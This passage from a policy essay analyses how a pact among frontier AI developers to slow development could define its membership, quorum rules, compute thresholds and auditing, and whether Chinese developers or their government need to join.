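The count of seven frontier developers may be wrong. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* lists Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and ByteDance with DeepSeek and Alibaba among the most notable Chinese AI companies. If those four were added, 11 developers would each hold a veto under a unanimity rule. The chance that all of them join would fall from 48 to 31 percent, assuming each had an independent 90 percent chance of joining. A quorum of five would be easier to reach, but five Chinese developers could then activate the pact without any American developer.

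### Keeping the list current

Epoch estimates that frontier training compute grows four to five times a year. At that rate, the tenfold gap between the European and Californian thresholds equals about a year and a half of growth. A pact with a fixed FLOP threshold would soon cover companies well behind the leaders, and a unanimity rule would give each of them a veto.

SB 53 requires an annual review of its definitions. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change them. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The department cannot make the changes itself. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power. Rival companies would probably be at least as reluctant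 to let someone else change their list of frontier developers.

If the list of developers never changed, a developer that had rented out most of its chips and stopped competing would keep its veto. The same flaw still keeps the test ban treaty from taking effect. Revising the list every six months avoids this, but the pact would need rules for at least three events.

- **A new developer appears.** A rich startup with no product could train a frontier model and still have no revenue from the previous year. Anthropic's alternative test, $1 billion of research spending, would catch it. Under a compute threshold, the newcomer also raises the total. Suppose OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had activated a pact with their 80.6 percent, and a newcomer then arrived with 500,000 H100e. Their share would fall to 74.5 percent. The pact should say that a later arrival can't switch it off.
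- **A developer falls behind.** An auditor could remove it at the next revision. If it has already signed, it could stay bound by the limits while no longer counting towards the quorum.
- **Two developers merge.** If Meta and xAI merged, they would have 26 percent of the American group's compute and a veto, and Anthropic would lose its influence just as C did when D and E merged. Under a headcount, a merger removes a party, and the pact would have to say whether the required number falls too. SB 53's treatment of affiliates offers a way to count companies under common control as one, which would also stop a developer from splitting itself into several signatories.

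### Who would certify the quorum?

Epoch's estimates are probably too imprecise to determine whether a pact has started. The range for Google is 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e, because outsiders don't know how the company divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and other work. Of the five, only OpenAI has directly disclosed its capacity over several years, and it reported that capacity in units of electrical power.

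A certifier would therefore need access to internal records. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, as Amodei reports in his second essay, and OpenAI has promised to admit them. Evaluators with that access could pass the compute figures to an auditor. The auditor would still lack the same records from Meta, Google and xAI, and would need them to calculate any developer's share.

The companies might also shop around for a lenient auditor. Anthropic has the same worry about safety evaluators, and suggests that a government agency rate the evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign highly rated ones at random. This method would also suit a quorum, since an auditor's judgement about a few thousand chips could force several companies to slow down.

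Giving the job to an agency raises a different worry, that the agency would become a single point of failure. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made this complaint about the regulator in Amodei's legislative plan, according to Freedom Bunker. A certifier would have less power than that regulator if the pact fixed the formula and the counting date in advance. It would still have to decide what counts as a frontier developer's compute, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

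### Do Chinese developers have to be in the quorum?

The main argument for including Chinese developers is that a slowdown without them uses up the American lead. If the lead is six to 12 months and Chinese developers keep their present pace, an American pact can delay development by six to 12 months before they catch up. In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down would provide "even an extra year or two", according to The Indian Express. That lead would allow one year at most.

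Amodei's answer is to slow China as well, by restricting its access to chips and making it harder to steal or copy American models. If such measures slowed Chinese developers by a quarter for two years, American developers would gain another six months. Mowshowitz agrees that there are other ways to restrain China and thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

The evidence on chips partly supports them. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by Blablová and Rahman, reports that China's leading developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, still rely mainly on Nvidia hardware. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. But DeepSeek's results show that a developer can stay close with much less compute, and smuggling weakens the export controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server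 imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, may matter more than chips. If Chinese developers depend heavily on it, they would slow down when the American leaders did, and leaving them out of the quorum would do less harm. If they could keep up their pace without American models, the six to 12 months would run out on schedule. The size of the gap alone doesn't show which is true, because a follower that copies and one that is slightly slower can be equally far behind.

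Requiring Chinese developers to join also has a serious drawback, because it would give their government a veto. China might reasonably ask for looser chip export controls in return for its signature, and American officials who already fear losing the lead could be drawn into bargaining over them before any company had slowed down. Amodei wants to pursue coordination but keep the controls.

A compute threshold would be especially awkward for Chinese developers, because to be counted they would have to declare all their chips, including any smuggled ones. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e of compute has been smuggled, so the undeclared part could be larger than xAI's entire stock. A developer with smuggled chips would have a strong reason to refuse the audit or understate its total.

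The quorum would have to include either all the leading Chinese developers or the Chinese government on their behalf, because if it named only one company, the others could carry on. The government is the more practical choice because it could bind companies that weren't on the list when the pact was written.

A pact could also require China's participation only for a longer slowdown. American developers could start without China and delay by a total of perhaps three months at most, well within even the low estimate of their lead. Going past that limit would require Chinese participation or new evidence that Chinese developers had also slowed, so China could block the extension but not the start. Chinese developers might still prefer to use the three months to catch up, so the American companies would have to be willing to lose that much of their lead and get nothing from China in return.
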